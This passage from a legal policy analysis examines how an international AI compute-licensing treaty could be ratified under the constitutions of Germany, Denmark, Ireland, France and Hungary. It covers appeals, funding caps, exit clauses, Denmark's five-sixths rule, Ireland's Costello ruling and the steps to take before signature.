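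The 12 hours matter little, since the cluster in the example would perform less than 2% of the threshold in that time. The right to refuse is the more serious concession, because it lets a government keep a dangerous run going. If the drafters consider this unacceptable, they can make the agency's request binding. That would probably be a transfer of sovereign powers, which is easier to approve in Germany than in Poland or Hungary.

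### Appeals, money and reports

A company refused a licence under the second design can sue the national regulator in its own country's courts. The court cannot review the refusal well if the agency withholds the evidence behind its advice, so the treaty should require the agency to give the court that evidence, confidentially where necessary.

National courts may disagree, so a training run that a German court blocks might be lawful in Poland, which would give developers a reason to train there. The drafters could create a small tribunal that national judges could ask how to interpret the treaty, much as Italian judges consulted the EU's Court of Justice in *Taricco*. If its answers were only advisory, the tribunal could not guarantee uniform rulings, but it would not displace German courts and so would avoid the problem that made the patent court need a two-thirds majority.

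The *Tentative Draft* would let its Executive Council set the upper and lower limits on members' budget contributions. The German rescue fund cases suggest that the treaty itself should contain the upper limit and require unanimity to exceed it. The limit has to be high enough for the agency to hire good staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors would cost about $10 million a year at $100,000 each and $100 million at $1 million each. A tight cap protects parliaments from unexpected costs, but any single member could then keep the agency short of money by vetoing an increase.

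The second design does not need a shared compensation fund. Each state licenses its own companies, so it can compensate them under its own law if it stops a run unlawfully.

The treaty should give parliaments 30 days' notice of any council vote on the threshold, together with the supporting documents. Denmark's parliament is a good model for how they could use that time. Krunke and Baumbach describe how the Danish government does not vote for an EU proposal if a majority of parliament's European Policy Committee opposes it. Lawyers disagree about whether this procedure is legally or only politically binding, but governments respect it. A month's delay would matter little for the threshold, because at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 9% in that time.

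### The exit clause

A two-year notice period would probably satisfy the German and French courts. The treaty should also state that a member gives notice in accordance with its own constitutional requirements, because these differ between countries. The German government can leave a treaty without a vote in parliament, but section 19 of the Danish constitution requires parliament's consent to end any treaty that parliament approved.

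Confidentiality duties should continue after a member leaves the agency. Otherwise a departing government could give its own developers what it had learned about their competitors. The agency would struggle to enforce these duties against a former member, so inspectors should take as few secrets as possible out of a data centre.

### Denmark's five-sixths rule

If the EU joined the treaty together with its members, as it did with the Canadian trade agreement, all 27 states would normally have to ratify it. Denmark and Ireland would then be among the states where ratification is hardest.

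Section 20 of Denmark's constitution lets parliament delegate powers to international authorities by a majority of five sixths of its members, or 150 of 179. If a bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. Krunke (2014), in *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*, explains that voters reject the bill only if a majority vote against it and that majority is at least 30% of the electorate. If half the electorate voted, a treaty could therefore survive a 55% to 45% defeat, because the votes against would come to 27.5% of the electorate.

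Justitsministeriet's *Redegørelse for visse forfatningsretlige spørgsmål i forbindelse med Danmarks ratifikation* (2004), a paper by the Danish justice ministry, says the rule covers bodies whose acts bind people or companies directly. It does not cover bodies whose decisions bind only states, even if other members can outvote Denmark. Nor does the ministry regard a decision as having direct effect if it applies in Denmark only because a Danish statute provides for it. The first two designs should therefore need only a simple majority, while the third would need the section 20 procedure.

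The third design is close to what the drafters of section 20 had in mind in 1953. Their report, quoted in Justitsministeriet's *Notat om det uskrevne grundlovsforbud* (2019), named the international control of atomic energy as an example of the organisations Denmark might want to join. The note also gives some support to escorted inspections. Danish law already lets foreign authorities examine certain investment funds in Denmark, while Danish authorities keep the power to take decisions and use compulsion.

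Section 20 of Denmark's constitution allows delegation only to international authorities, not to the authorities of another country. A treaty that gave American or Chinese officials their own powers over Danish data centres would probably require a constitutional amendment. Parliament would have to pass the amendment twice, with an election in between, and at least 40% of the electorate would then have to approve it in a referendum. Drafters who want Denmark as a member should therefore give inspection powers to the agency's own staff.

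Denmark's ratification of the patent court agreement shows that section 20 is demanding but workable. According to Thomsen's *Recent developments in Danish patent law and case law*, the government presented its bill in October 2013 and Denmark ratified the agreement in June 2014. The government did not obtain a five-sixths majority in parliament, but voters approved the agreement in a referendum in May 2014. A referendum on an AI agency might be harder to win than one on patents.

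### Ireland after *Costello*

Ireland has no fixed majority for transferring powers. If a treaty conflicts with the constitution, the people must approve an amendment in a referendum, as they did in 2001 for the International Criminal Court.

The most relevant ruling concerns the same trade agreement with Canada that came before the German and French courts. Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of the Irish parliament, challenged the agreement's investment tribunal. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Costello v The Government of Ireland* (2022), Ireland's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the constitution prevented ratification as Irish law then stood, but by six votes to one that parliament could remove the obstacle by amending the Arbitration Act 2010. The law firm Debevoise (2022) explains that the amendment would let Irish courts supervise the tribunal's awards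 when an investor tried to enforce them.

France's Constitutional Council had accepted the same tribunal in 2017, but the Irish judges were concerned about whether their own courts could refuse to enforce an award. The Irish ruling is an unreliable guide to other treaties because all seven judges wrote separate judgments and, as Doyle points out in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, different majorities formed on each issue.

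The judges had described the repair in detail, but Ireland took more than three years to legislate. Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, then challenged the new law, according to The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin MEP sues Government over EU-Canada trade deal law* (2026). The case was due to be heard in October, according to The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin MEP Lynn Boylan’s Canada-EU trade deal challenge to be heard* (2026). No ruling is known as of early December.

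Ireland has many large data centres, so an AI treaty would lose much of its value if Ireland stayed out. The second design fits *Costello* well, because an Irish regulator would decide on licences and Irish courts could review its decisions. Under the third design, a foreign body's refusal would bind a company in Dublin. If Irish courts had no power to review or disregard the refusal, the government would probably need a referendum. The treaty might avoid the need for a referendum by letting national courts refuse to enforce an agency decision on narrow constitutional grounds, but courts in every other member state could then do the same.

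### When to amend a constitution

Amending the constitution is the better route if safeguards would make a power the treaty needs ineffective. For example, if surprise visits work only when no national official knows about them, requiring a national official to escort the inspectors would defeat their purpose. In that case, France should amend its constitution, as it did for the International Criminal Court.

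Hungary's government has enough votes to pass the amendment that the third design would need there. In Germany, an amendment could support an independent licensing board, much as parliament's 1992 addition to Article 88 supports the European Central Bank's independence. Such an amendment could not cure a breach of Article 79(3).

A failed constitutional amendment can leave a government worse off than a narrower treaty would have, as France found with the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages. Denmark's constitution can be amended only after an election and a referendum in which at least 40% of the electorate votes yes. This is so difficult that a drafter should change the treaty instead.

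### The steps before signature

Most repairs are cheap while negotiators can still change the text. The Danish ministry dated its paper on the proposed European constitution 22 November 2004, 24 days after governments had signed it. If the ministry had found a serious problem, 25 governments would have had to reopen their agreement. An AI treaty should go through the following steps first:

1. The negotiators choose a design and decide whether the EU will be a party alongside its members.
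2. Each government's constitutional lawyers state in writing whether the draft transfers sovereign powers, and which majority it needs.
3. Governments get outside advice on doubtful clauses. France's can consult the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser, and Hungary's can ask the Constitutional Court to interpret the Fundamental Law.
4. Governments give their parliaments the draft and count votes. The opposition should see it early wherever its votes are necessary, as they would be for 420 votes in Germany or 150 in Denmark.
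5. The negotiators write the safeguards into the treaty. A joint declaration can settle an ambiguity, as it did for the European Stability Mechanism, but it is a poor way to add a limit that some members do not want.
6. Governments prepare any constitutional amendments and national laws, and check that they can provide escorts and a judge at short notice.
7. The negotiators agree that no licensing or inspection duty applies until a state has ratified the treaty, and then sign it.

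Once governments have signed the treaty, France should refer it to its Constitutional Council before other countries ratify it. If the Council objected to a clause and France could not amend its constitution to allow it, the governments could still change the treaty without asking parliaments to approve it twice.
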